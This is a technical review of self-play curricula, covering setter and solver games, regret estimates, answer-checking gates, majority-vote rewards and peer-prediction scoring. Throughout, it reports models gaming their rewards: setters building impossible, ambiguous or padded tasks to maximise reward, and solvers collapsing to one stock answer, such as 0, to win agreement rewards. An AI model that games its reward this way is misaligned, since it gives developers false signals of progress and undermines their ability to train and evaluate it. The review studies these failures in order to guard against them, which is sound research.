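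Without imitation, Bob solved none of the test tasks, which the researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training. With it, Bob learned to push, flip, lift and stack blocks. Solvers trained directly on those tasks with hand-designed curricula never learned to lift or stack. Plappert and colleagues also had each player face past versions of its opponent in 20% of games, to keep training stable and prevent forgetting. A language-model setter could give a solver something to imitate only if it supplied a worked solution with each task.

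### Unsolvable mazes and a second solver

Alice can't set Bob an impossible goal, because she has to reach it first, but a setter that draws a maze doesn't have to solve it. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), a setter places the solver, the goal and up to 50 walls on a 13 by 13 grid. Minimax training makes the game zero-sum by rewarding the setter with the negative of the solver's score, so the setter does best by walling off the goal. The same thing happened when the setter could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the researchers lifted the limit on those forces, the solver's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

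Their remedy, PAIRED, adds a second solver, the antagonist, as the setter's ally. The setter earns the difference between the two solvers' scores. If π is the solver's policy, α the ally's, θ the maze and U the average score, then

Regret(π, α, θ) = U(α, θ) − U(π, θ).

Both solvers score zero in an impossible maze, so the setter earns nothing for building one. To earn a reward, it must build a maze that the ally can solve and the solver can't, or that the ally solves faster. Each round has four steps:

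1. The setter builds a maze.
2. The solver and the ally each attempt it several times.
3. The system estimates regret as the ally's best score minus the solver's average score.
4. An update trains the setter and the ally to increase this number and the solver to reduce it.

The scoring also favours easier mazes among those the solver fails. An agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the share of the allowed time it used. If the solver fails, the regret is 0.91 for a maze that the ally finishes in a tenth of the allowed time, and 0.55 for one that takes the ally half of it. As in the first Alice and Bob game, the setter does best with the quickest task that the solver still can't complete.

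Step 3 can overestimate regret when luck affects the outcome. Suppose the ally and the solver are equally good, and each makes eight attempts at a pass-or-fail task with a chance *p* of success on each attempt. The ally's best score averages 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ and the solver's mean score averages *p*, so the estimated regret averages (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)⁸. This is exactly the Absolute Zero Reasoner's reward, and the four-way guess again earns about 0.65, even though the ally and the solver are equally good. Dennis and colleagues use the ally's best score because it makes the setter's reward less noisy. Using the ally's average instead would remove the bias but add noise.

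### What PAIRED's guarantee requires

Dennis and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 2, about where this game ends up if it settles. Suppose the solver, the ally and the setter are at a Nash equilibrium, and the ally and the setter are also jointly playing a best response to the solver. Then the solver's policy π achieves

min over π of max over α and θ of [U(α, θ) − U(π, θ)].

This means that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. The proof treats the setter and the ally as a single player, so the game becomes a two-player zero-sum game against the solver. The result then follows from the minimax theorem, a standard result about such games.

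A minimax-regret policy is valuable because it solves every solvable maze if two conditions hold. First, some single policy must be able to solve them all. Second, the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread of scores among successes or among failures. The scoring in the maze experiments doesn't meet the second condition. Successes earn 0.1 to 1 and failures earn 0, so the gap is only 0.1 while the spread among successes is 0.9. If the best possible score in a long maze is 0.3, a solver that always fails there has a regret of only 0.3, which may be less than its regret for being slow in an easier maze.

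The requirement that the setter and the ally respond jointly is also easy to violate. Suppose the setter can build either an open maze, which the solver and the ally already solve equally fast, or a locked maze, which requires fetching a key. The solver can't use keys. The table shows the regret the setter and the ally earn, counting each success as 1.

| Setter builds | Ally can't use keys | Ally can use keys |
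|---|---|---|
| Open maze | 0 | 0 |
| Locked maze | 0 | 1 |

Training starts in the top left cell. If the setter alone switches to locked mazes, both solvers fail and the setter still earns 0. If the ally alone learns to use keys, it gains nothing, because there are no locked mazes. The solver has no reason to learn either. All three are therefore at a Nash equilibrium in which the solver doesn't learn to open locked doors.

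The setter and the ally could earn 1 by changing their strategies together, so they aren't playing a joint best response and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. For this case, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that at any Nash equilibrium, the solver does at least as well as the ally in every maze. This result holds here but doesn't help, because both fail every locked maze.

The setter loses nothing by occasionally building a locked maze, so chance could break this deadlock. The ally would have to stumble on the key and then the door often enough to learn from it. In a larger space of tasks, this could take a very long time.

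Dennis and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they had the setter draw mazes by choosing what to put in each grid square in turn. The mazes the solver completed had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the original method. They suspect that the untrained setter produced mostly impossible mazes, so neither solver could learn and the setter received no useful reward. They advise checking, before training begins, that a setter making random choices can produce feasible tasks.

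Two other versions of PAIRED had no fixed ally. One compared the best member of a population of solvers with the population's average. The other used two solvers and treated whichever was doing better as the ally. Both did worse than the original. This fits the theory that the setter and the ally need to coordinate, but the changes also altered how the system estimated regret.

The researchers tested whether each method's training carried over to mazes the solvers had never seen, with ten trials per maze for each of five training runs. PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 40% of trials in a maze called Labyrinth and 18% in one called Maze. Solvers from minimax training succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on randomly placed walls failed every trial in both. PAIRED was clearly better, but its 18% was nine successes in 50 trials.

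### Regret that training can't remove

Even a perfect measure of regret can lead the setter to useless tasks. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other, and the solver can't see which maze it is in. It scores 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. The best it can do is choose at random, which averages 0. Regret is the gap between that average and the 1 that a policy suited to the particular maze would always score, so the solver's regret is 1 and no training can reduce it.

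The setter can also build ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0, so regret can't exceed 0.9 even if the solver always fails. At equilibrium the setter therefore builds only T-mazes, half of each kind. The solver achieves the smallest possible worst-case regret, as the theory promises, but may still be very poor at ordinary mazes.

Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. The T-maze has the same flaw as the digest questions in the earlier payoff table. Regret is usually defined by comparing the solver with the best policy for each maze separately, and that policy can use information the solver has no way to get.

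Another of their experiments shows how much a solver can lose this way. The solver chooses one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct, and the setter decides whether to reveal the answer. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but the scores are ten times as large when the answer is hidden. Guessing at random gives a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. A system that selected tasks by exact regret almost always hid the answer, and its solver never learned to pull the correct lever even when told which one it was.

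ReMiDi, the proposed solution, solves a series of games, starting with the ordinary regret game. It then freezes the solver's behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels the setter chose, where a situation includes everything the solver has seen and done so far. It removes those levels from the setter's options and plays the regret game again on the rest. In the T-maze example, the solver learns to choose an arm at random in the first game, and only ordinary mazes are left for the second.

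Beukman and colleagues prove that each game preserves the solver's original worst-case guarantee and its regret on the levels already removed. The worst-case regret on the remaining levels can fall but can't rise. Game theorists call this kind of extra condition a refinement, a rule for choosing among equilibria that the basic definition treats as equally good.

In practice, ReMiDi runs for a fixed number of games, such as four, and uses a single network as the solver throughout. This solver learned to pull the correct lever whenever the answer was visible, and when the answer was hidden, it guessed as well as the other solver. It also did better on ordinary mazes and on four simulated walking robots.

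The method requires knowing which situations each set of levels can produce. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their simulations, but it would be much harder for tasks written in ordinary language. A language-model setter could also reword the same guessing task endlessly, and each version would look new to the solver.

They designed these experiments to produce stagnation, and they say it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that existing systems measure regret too poorly to maximize it this fully.

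### How well the estimates track regret

Most systems after PAIRED dropped both the ally and the trained setter. They generate levels at random, score each one with an estimate of regret, and have the solver replay the highest-scoring ones. Prioritised Level Replay works this way, and ACCEL extends it by making random changes to high-scoring levels.

The two usual estimates of regret use the solver's prediction, at each step, of how well the attempt will turn out. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the solver's best score so far on a level and subtracts its predicted score, averaged over the attempt. Positive Value Loss averages the amounts by which the attempt went better than predicted and ignores the steps where it went worse.

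In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested both estimates on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, with the solver's success rate *p* spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the levels. They compared the estimates with *p* and with *p*(1 − *p*), which they call learnability and which is the product *s*(1 − *s*) in the payoff table. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and had a slight positive correlation with success rate. Positive Value Loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it also gave high scores to levels the solver had mastered.

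These tests didn't directly compare the estimates with true regret. But if a level is solvable and can only end in success or failure, its regret is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the success rate. An estimate that rises with the success rate therefore tends to rank such levels in the wrong order.

The levels these systems stored for replay were mostly of little use for training. On average over training, the solver already completed them 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the system and the estimate. Their average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25.

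Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, selects levels directly by their learnability, *p*(1 − *p*). By default, it generates 5,000 random levels, runs the solver on each to measure *p*, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The solver then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels, and the system repeats the selection every 50 rounds. In the navigation task, the solver completed the selected levels 59% of the time on average, and their learnability averaged 0.22.

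To compare the resulting solvers, they generated 10,000 solvable levels and measured each solver's success on the levels where it did worst. The new method outperformed the replay methods on this test in single-robot navigation and two kinds of grid world. It also did better in navigation with several robots. The methods did about equally well across all 10,000 single-robot levels, so the gain came mainly from the hardest ones.

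Another comparison suggests that the problem lies in the estimates of regret, rather than in regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues used 1 − *p* to select levels from those they knew to be solvable. This performed as well as Sampling for Learnability in single-robot navigation. When they included unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly because it gave those levels the highest priority. Regret was therefore a good guide only with outside information about which levels were solvable.

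Learnability doesn't need that information, because impossible levels score 0. A two-way guess still gets the highest score, as the payoff table showed, and Rutherford and colleagues restrict the method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Using a random generator instead of a trained setter also helps, because the generator doesn't learn to produce more levels that depend on luck.

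### When random tasks are no longer enough

Later work has split between measuring learnability and improving estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses *p*(1 − *p*) to choose levels, citing the poor correlations that Rutherford and colleagues found. *TRACED* (2025) proposes a new approximation to regret.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, also propose a new estimate of regret and argue for bringing back the trained setter. They added a key and a locked door to the usual maze. In most random levels the solver can walk around the door, and the very few levels that require the key are potentially the hardest to learn. Sampling for Learnability did poorly in this maze. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final result of an attempt may provide too little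 information when a few levels demand much more complex behaviour than the rest.

Their estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, is meant to detect when an attempt went worse than it could have. It takes the solver's highest predicted score over a stretch of the attempt and subtracts its prediction at the end of that stretch, adjusting for any reward earned on the way. If the solver came close to the goal and then wandered off, the drop suggests a better result was possible. Because the solver's predictions can be too optimistic about impossible levels, any level it has never solved scores zero. This rule also means the setter earns nothing for a solvable level until the solver first solves it, so the solver could miss out on being taught a locked maze, much as it did in the two-by-two example.

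Mead and colleagues also had the setter add each part of the maze as the solver comes to see it, instead of drawing the whole maze in advance. The setter receives a share of the reward for each stretch of the solver's attempt, because a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which walls led to it.

In mazes without keys, this new setter eventually did as well as the replay methods, while a setter that drew the whole maze first did far worse than either. In 13-by-13 mazes with keys, the new setter did best, and its advantage grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide. It took about four times as long to train as the replay methods, so Mead and colleagues suggest that replay may be preferable in small worlds where the results are similar. The extra training time is easier to justify when useful tasks are so rare that random generation seldom finds one.

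## Checking that each task has a right answer

In a simulated world, the simulator can check whether Bob has rebuilt Alice's stack of blocks. But a language model that writes tasks may write a question with two defensible answers or supply a false answer key, and the solver can then fail however well it reasons. If the setter's reward rises with the solver's failures, either mistake can increase that reward.

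Suppose a program prints one of four strings at random, each equally likely. The system runs it once and records the output as the correct answer. The solver then has a one-in-four chance of matching that answer on each attempt, which gives the setter almost the maximum reward under the Absolute Zero Reasoner's rule. The rule gives no reward when every attempt fails, but it still rewards the setter when the solver sometimes matches the recorded answer by luck.

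A gate filters proposed tasks before they enter the training data. The usual gate for programs is the two-run check in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which runs a program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. A program with *m* equally likely outputs gives the same output twice with probability 1/*m*, so half of all coin-flip programs pass. With five runs, one in 16 would pass. Each run also needs its own process, because Python changes the order of a set of strings only when it restarts. The gate checks only that a task has one answer, so the scrambled arithmetic described earlier still passes.

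### Seven runs with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues tested how much of a game's stability comes from the gate and how much from the rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, to play both roles for up to 700 steps. The solver had to predict what a Python program prints. The gate let a program into the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Without it, every response the system could parse went in.

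They also varied both rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreement among its 16 attempts, measured as the share that gave the same answer. The setter always earned one minus the solver's success rate, with success measured against either the program's real output or the output the setter had claimed for it.

To test whether Python itself was causing the trouble, they repeated the runs in a small language they had invented, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 2), MUL(y, 3)) gives 6 when x is 1 and y is 2. The table shows accuracy on held-out tasks.

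| Setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
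| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Untrained model | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, every gated run learned, while every ungated run ended up performing far worse than the untrained model. The ungated models also got worse at working out inputs and at writing code.

The small language can't produce an ambiguous program, which helps separate the effect of ambiguous programs from the effect of rewarding agreement. Ungated solvers rewarded for agreement got worse there too, so ambiguous programs can't be the whole explanation. Ungated solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy because the pool had no ambiguous programs. In Python, the same kind of solver collapsed as the pool filled with programs that had no reliable answer.

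Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the rewards, and that no reward they tested is enough without one. The Python results are stark, but the conclusion is limited because all the runs used one small model and the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs. It also leaves out one of the eight possible combinations, the gated run with claimed outputs for the setter and real outputs for the solver. The small-language scores come from 150 test expressions, so each has a standard error of about 0.04. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are well outside that error, but the gains from 0.53 to about 0.61 are less certain.

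Pu and colleagues' explanation for the ungated Python runs with real outputs is also incomplete. They say the reward became uninformative, which would explain why the solver stopped learning but not why it lost nearly all the ability it started with.

### Why agreement pays most on bad tasks

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at a clean program give the right output and the other four give four different wrong ones. Each right answer earns 12/16 and each wrong one 1/16, for an average of 0.58. A solver that answers 0 to every program earns 1 every time.

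Each update strengthens whichever answer is already most common. On a clean program this is often the right one, because the model can partly follow the code. On an ambiguous program, correct reasoning doesn't lead to any single answer, so a stock answer can more easily become the most common. Pu and colleagues argue that agreement is easiest to reach on such tasks, and that they earn the solver more reward than clean tasks once it has settled on a false consensus. An agreement reward therefore gives bad data a large influence on training.

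Among the ungated Python runs with an agreement reward, the one whose setter was scored against real outputs collapsed in fewer steps than the one whose setter was scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In their explanation, access to the truth leads the setter to write clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver most easily agrees with itself.

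This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. Both could be true if clean programs help the attempts converge early and ambiguous ones matter more later, but the experiments don't separate those stages. In the small language, the setter with access to the truth also ended with the better solver, at 0.38 against 0.18. The paradox is best read as a single observation about speed, but it does show that giving the setter access to the truth doesn't protect a solver rewarded for agreement.

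### How leaky a gate can be

Real gates make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also tried a gate that admitted a fraction ε of the tasks that failed the check. They used the version in which neither reward depended on real outputs, and tested seven values of ε from 0 to 1.

The gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training tasks was an early warning, jumping from 0.16 to 0.44 at 5% leakage, the lowest level tested. Accuracy on held-out output prediction hardly changed at that level, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A team that watched only the average over several kinds of test would have missed this collapse, because at 40% leakage that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value. It fell below that value only at 70%.

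These thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other systems, because ε isn't the share of bad tasks in the pool. If a share *b* of the setter's tasks fail the check, the bad share of newly admitted tasks is

ε*b* / (ε*b* + 1 − *b*).

If the gate passes every good task and 20% of bad ones, about 5% of the tasks that pass are bad when a fifth of the setter's tasks are bad, and 64% are bad when nine-tenths are. Training can change the share of bad tasks the setter produces, so a gate that is good enough at the start may not be later. Pu and colleagues think this kind of feedback explains why they saw a collapse at lower error rates than theory predicts for a fixed set of tasks.

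Loosening the gate didn't let in more useful tasks in these runs. The share of tasks that entered the pool stayed flat up to 20% leakage, and the strict gate gave the best final accuracy. Pu and colleagues also tried a strict gate for 150 steps followed by 5% leakage. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. That is odd, because 5% leakage from the first step had done almost no harm. Chance differences between runs may therefore be large, so the exact thresholds deserve little weight.

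### A gate without a program to run

For many useful questions, no program can confirm the answer. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for one such case, in which a model is trained to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. The setter starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, runs its own searches and writes a question that should lead to that answer. The same model then tries to answer the question from the documents the setter found, without searching, and the question is kept only if this attempt succeeds. The solver must then search from scratch to answer it, and the setter's reward is one minus the solve rate.

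The check accounted for most of the benefit. The untrained seven-billion-parameter model averaged 48.2 on three sets of general questions and 36.5 on four sets of multi-step questions. Self-play without the check raised these scores only to 49.5 and 36.7. With the check, they reached 58.5 and 38.2.

A gate can pass a question that makes sense only with the setter's source documents. For example, a setter given five biographies can generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" It has a clear answer given those five documents, so it passes the gate, but the solver can't answer it without them. Lu and colleagues countered this by mixing unrelated documents, which the setter hadn't been given, into the check. Questions that depend on a particular set of documents then tend to fail. Adding four documents raised the scores to 60.0 and 41.6, but adding seven lowered them to 57.8 and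 35.9, which Lu and colleagues attribute to confusion during the check.

### The solver's own vote as the answer key

Some systems do without outside answers altogether and treat the solver's most common answer as correct. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did this with two separate models that start from the same base. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times. If *p* is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the setter earns

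1 − 2|*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The solver then trains on questions for which between three and seven of the ten attempts match the vote.

This reward is highest when half the attempts disagree with the key, and an ambiguous question can produce that split. One example is the question "A bag holds three red and five blue marbles. Ana draws two. What is the probability that one is red?" The answer is 15/28 if "one" means exactly one and 9/14 if it means at least one. If ten attempts split evenly between these answers, the setter earns the maximum reward of 1. A clear question on which nine of the ten attempts agree earns 0.2, and the filter then discards it, although its key is more likely to be right.

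The answer keys got worse as training went on. Huang and colleagues checked samples of them against answers from two stronger models, GPT-4o and, in a separate analysis, Gemini. The last column gives the solver's average score on mathematics benchmarks, which began at 42.6.

| Round | Keys correct, judged by GPT-4o | Keys correct, judged by Gemini | Solver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
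| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact share of correct keys is uncertain, but both found a steep fall. Wrong keys don't fully explain the drop in the solver's score. The four-billion-parameter solver in the table was still improving in the third round, when about half its keys were wrong by Gemini's count. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its keys were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce variety or amplify the model's existing biases.

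Chen and colleagues used a similar vote among four attempts but did not check the questions. One of their sample questions was 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, which comes to about 235.69. The solver rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235. If most of its other attempts did the same, training would have rewarded the mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct an error the model makes consistently.

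Their solver still improved, from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. The higher figures are the best scores at any point in 100 training steps, so a later decline wouldn't show up in them. On the equations, a solver rewarded only for correct formatting reached 55%, which accounts for much of the gain.

### Good problems don't prevent the collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) studied voting without a setter. A seven-billion-parameter solver trained on existing mathematics problems and was rewarded for matching the majority of its 32 attempts at each one. On two of the three problem sets, its best test scores were about as good as those from training on the true answers. On the third and hardest set, 17,398 mostly competition problems, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse.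 Its agreement reward rose sharply at the same time, because the solver had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* has an even plainer case.

In that 2026 paper, a three-billion-parameter model trained by majority vote on science questions correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but then gave 0 as its final answer. All its attempts gave 0, so they all earned full reward.

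These results cast doubt on the claim that a strict gate is enough. Competition problems have right answers, so they are roughly what a good gate would let through, and the agreement reward still led to collapse. Even with a gate, a solver can earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to everything. The gated runs of Pu and colleagues may have ended too soon to show a collapse. They used eight solver tasks per step, or at most 5,600 in all, whereas the solver of Shafayat and colleagues had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems before it declined. Pu and colleagues also applied a penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the original model, which may have helped prevent collapse.

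Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** True answers for 1% of the problems were enough to show when to stop.
- **Fixing the keys in advance.** Votes from the original model, stored before training, gave similar performance without the instability, because the solver could no longer change the key by changing its answers.
- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third prevented the collapse for three passes through the data.

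The third remedy is hard to combine with a trained setter because the setter's reward usually favours harder problems. Storing the answer keys in advance is also hard when the setter keeps writing new questions, although a fixed copy of the solver could vote on each one as it arrives.

### When wrong votes cancel out

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, training on the majority vote drives the solver towards its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. But a solver trains on many questions at once, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that this changes the result. Two of the three also worked on *R-Zero*.

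Each training step adds up the changes from a batch of questions. In one set of measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong answer key therefore does little harm unless many wrong keys push the model in the same direction.

Random errors show why. Suppose each attempt has a true reward *r* of 0 or 1, and the checker flips it with probability ε. The average reward becomes

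(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*.

The first ε is the same for every attempt, so subtracting the group's average in the update rule removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of rewards flipped, the average update is 40% of its normal size but has the same direction.

Wilson and colleagues compared the directions of updates using a cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they oppose each other. With 20% of rewards flipped at random, the estimated cosine with the true update was 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). When they instead flipped 20% by a rule, choosing the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. Flipping 31% by this rule lowered it to −0.13. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of attempts and had a cosine of 0.997, so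 its errors, like random ones, barely changed the update's direction.

Even so, the solver trained on true answers did better than the one trained on votes. After 20 steps, a vote among 64 attempts was right on 84.5% of held-out problems for the first solver and 77.2% for the second, up from 74.7% before training. The vote's errors also built up slightly faster across steps than random errors would.

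These experiments used a fixed set of problems, and a trained setter could stop the errors from cancelling out. If the solver tends to drop fractions in division, and division questions split its attempts, the setter gets more reward by writing more division questions. The errors are then biased in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues themselves expect voting to fail where mistakes recur across many questions. A designer who relies on votes should therefore check what the wrong keys have in common, as well as how many there are.

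They also disagree in part with Shafayat and colleagues about stored keys. In their tests, the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as the current model's but produced much less of the true update. Storing the keys may therefore improve stability but slow learning.

### Lessons from peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists have long studied how to pay people for honest judgements when nobody can check them, a problem known as peer prediction. The obvious scheme pays two people when their answers match, but like an agreement reward, it has an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer and the buyer learns nothing.

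Suppose two raters answer yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Each rater who makes an effort is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. If both make an effort, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If both say yes to everything, they always agree and earn 1.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, studied raters who can choose how much effort to put in. Their solution uses several tasks, rewarding raters for agreement on the same task and subtracting the agreement expected between answers to different tasks.

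| What both raters do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement on different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reverse every honest answer | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

If both raters say yes to everything, they now score zero, and so does one rater who does this while the other stays honest. If both reverse every answer, they score the same as if they had been honest, because the score doesn't depend on which label means yes.

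The subtraction matters even more when one answer is common. If 90% of the true answers are yes, an honest rater says yes 74% of the time. With simple agreement, a rater whose partner is honest earns 0.74 by always saying yes and only 0.68 by making an effort, so honesty isn't even an equilibrium. With the subtraction, the same rater earns 0 by always saying yes and about 0.06 by making an effort.

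This scheme works for two possible answers when the raters' judgements are positively correlated. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended it to any number of answers with a method called Correlated Agreement. For each pair of answers *a* and *b*, it considers

Δ(*a*, *b*) = P(*a* and *b* on the same task) − P(*a*)P(*b*).

A pair of ratings counts as a match if the two occur together on the same task more often than chance would predict. For example, "good" and "excellent" might match if raters often give them to the same restaurant. The score is again the match on a shared task minus the match on different tasks. Shnayder and colleagues proved that no equilibrium scores higher than honest reporting, and that honest reporting scores strictly higher than any strategy that ignores the task.

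In self-play, the subtraction would compare each attempt with the solver's answers to other questions. A solver that answers 0 to everything would get no reward, while an honest solver would lose little because different mathematics problems usually have different answers. The penalty would have to take effect before every attempt at a question gives the answer 0, because after that an update rule such as GRPO changes nothing.

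The guarantee covers strategies that ignore the task, but not a shortcut that reads the task and ignores what it asks. For example, if the solver always answers with the first number in the question, its attempts agree perfectly on each question and rarely agree across questions. This solver would score almost the maximum, and more than one that reasons and sometimes makes mistakes. Human raters who all judged essays by length would benefit in the same way. Attempts by one model are especially vulnerable to this problem because the same training shapes all of them.

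*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains that the theory also assumes tasks are drawn independently from one source. A trained setter breaks that assumption by choosing tasks for the reward they bring. A better way of scoring the solver also doesn't fix questions with two right answers, so a check is still needed to exclude them.

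## Keeping the setter on problems that teach something

Checking that a proof is valid doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. Even in Lean, which accepts only valid proofs, the setter described earlier increasingly wrote long "or" statements when it was rewarded only for difficulty. Bailey and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a third role, the guide, which judges how much each new theorem is likely to help with one that the solver can't yet prove.

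### A setter, a solver and a guide

All three roles start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model that already writes Lean proofs. The setter and the solver then train separately, while the guide stays frozen. Each round covers all 3,323 target theorems.

1. For every target that the solver has never proved, the setter reads the target and writes a simpler theorem that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new theorem, and Lean checks them.
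3. The guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
4. One update trains the solver on its correct proofs of theorems that it proved in at most half its attempts. Another trains the setter on a difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score.

The difficulty reward is 1 − *s*, but it drops to 0 if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. For the other factor, the guide rates a theorem's relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its premises as 1 if any are redundant and 0 if not. The score is

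max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)),

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 always gives 0. A lemma with relevance 4, a simple conclusion and no spare premises therefore scores 7 out of 8. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the setter earns 0.75 × 7/8, or about 0.66. An equally difficult theorem that joins three unrelated clauses with "or" earns nothing. If the two parts were added instead of multiplied, that theorem would still earn 0.75 for its difficulty, and a relevant but trivial lemma could earn even more.

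The guide relies partly on judgement from outside the model. Bailey and colleagues wrote its rubric during a long test run, reading the setter's theorems and telling the guide to mark down the flaws they found. They also trained the guide on 2,048 reviews written by GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model followed the required format only 54.7% of the time.

One of the main results is that, with the guide, "or" conclusions stayed about as rare as in the target set and conclusions kept roughly their normal length. But the rubric explicitly penalises complicated "or" conclusions, so this mainly shows that the setter learned to follow the rubric. A better test of the guide is whether the solver proves more targets.

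### How much the guide adds

Bailey and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions.

| Version | Setter sees an unproved target | Setter trains | Guide | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most, with a fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | Yes | Yes | No | Second, with a fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen setter | Yes | No | No | Third, but more than plain reinforcement learning |
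| No target shown | No | Yes | No | No more than plain reinforcement learning |

The ceilings come from fitting a curve to the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once. If *C* is the number of attempts so far, the curve is

R(*C*) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (*C*₀/*C*)ᴮ),

where R₀ is the starting share, *C*₀ sets the midpoint and B sets how quickly the curve flattens. As *C* grows, R approaches the ceiling A.

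The guide raises the fitted ceiling by 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. To estimate the error in a fitted ceiling, Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve 100 times, each time using a random half of its data. The ceilings had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and the team advises caution about smaller differences. The guide's effect is larger than that, but it is the difference between two fitted ceilings. If each has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of about 1.6 points, as large as the effect. Dropping the last 30% of the main run's data also moved its ceiling by 1.6%.

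The team appears to have run each version only once, and refitting a single run can't show how much a second run would differ. The full system was ahead of the version without the guide at every point in training, which is some evidence that the guide helps. But these points aren't independent, because the count is cumulative and an early lead tends to last.

The guide clearly changed what the setter wrote, but the evidence that it helped the solver prove more theorems is weak. It may help more in longer runs, since the setter without a guide took about four million attempts to settle into degenerate behavior. There is better evidence for a gain from the whole system, whose fitted ceiling is 7% above that of plain reinforcement learning. The guide accounts for well under half of that gain.

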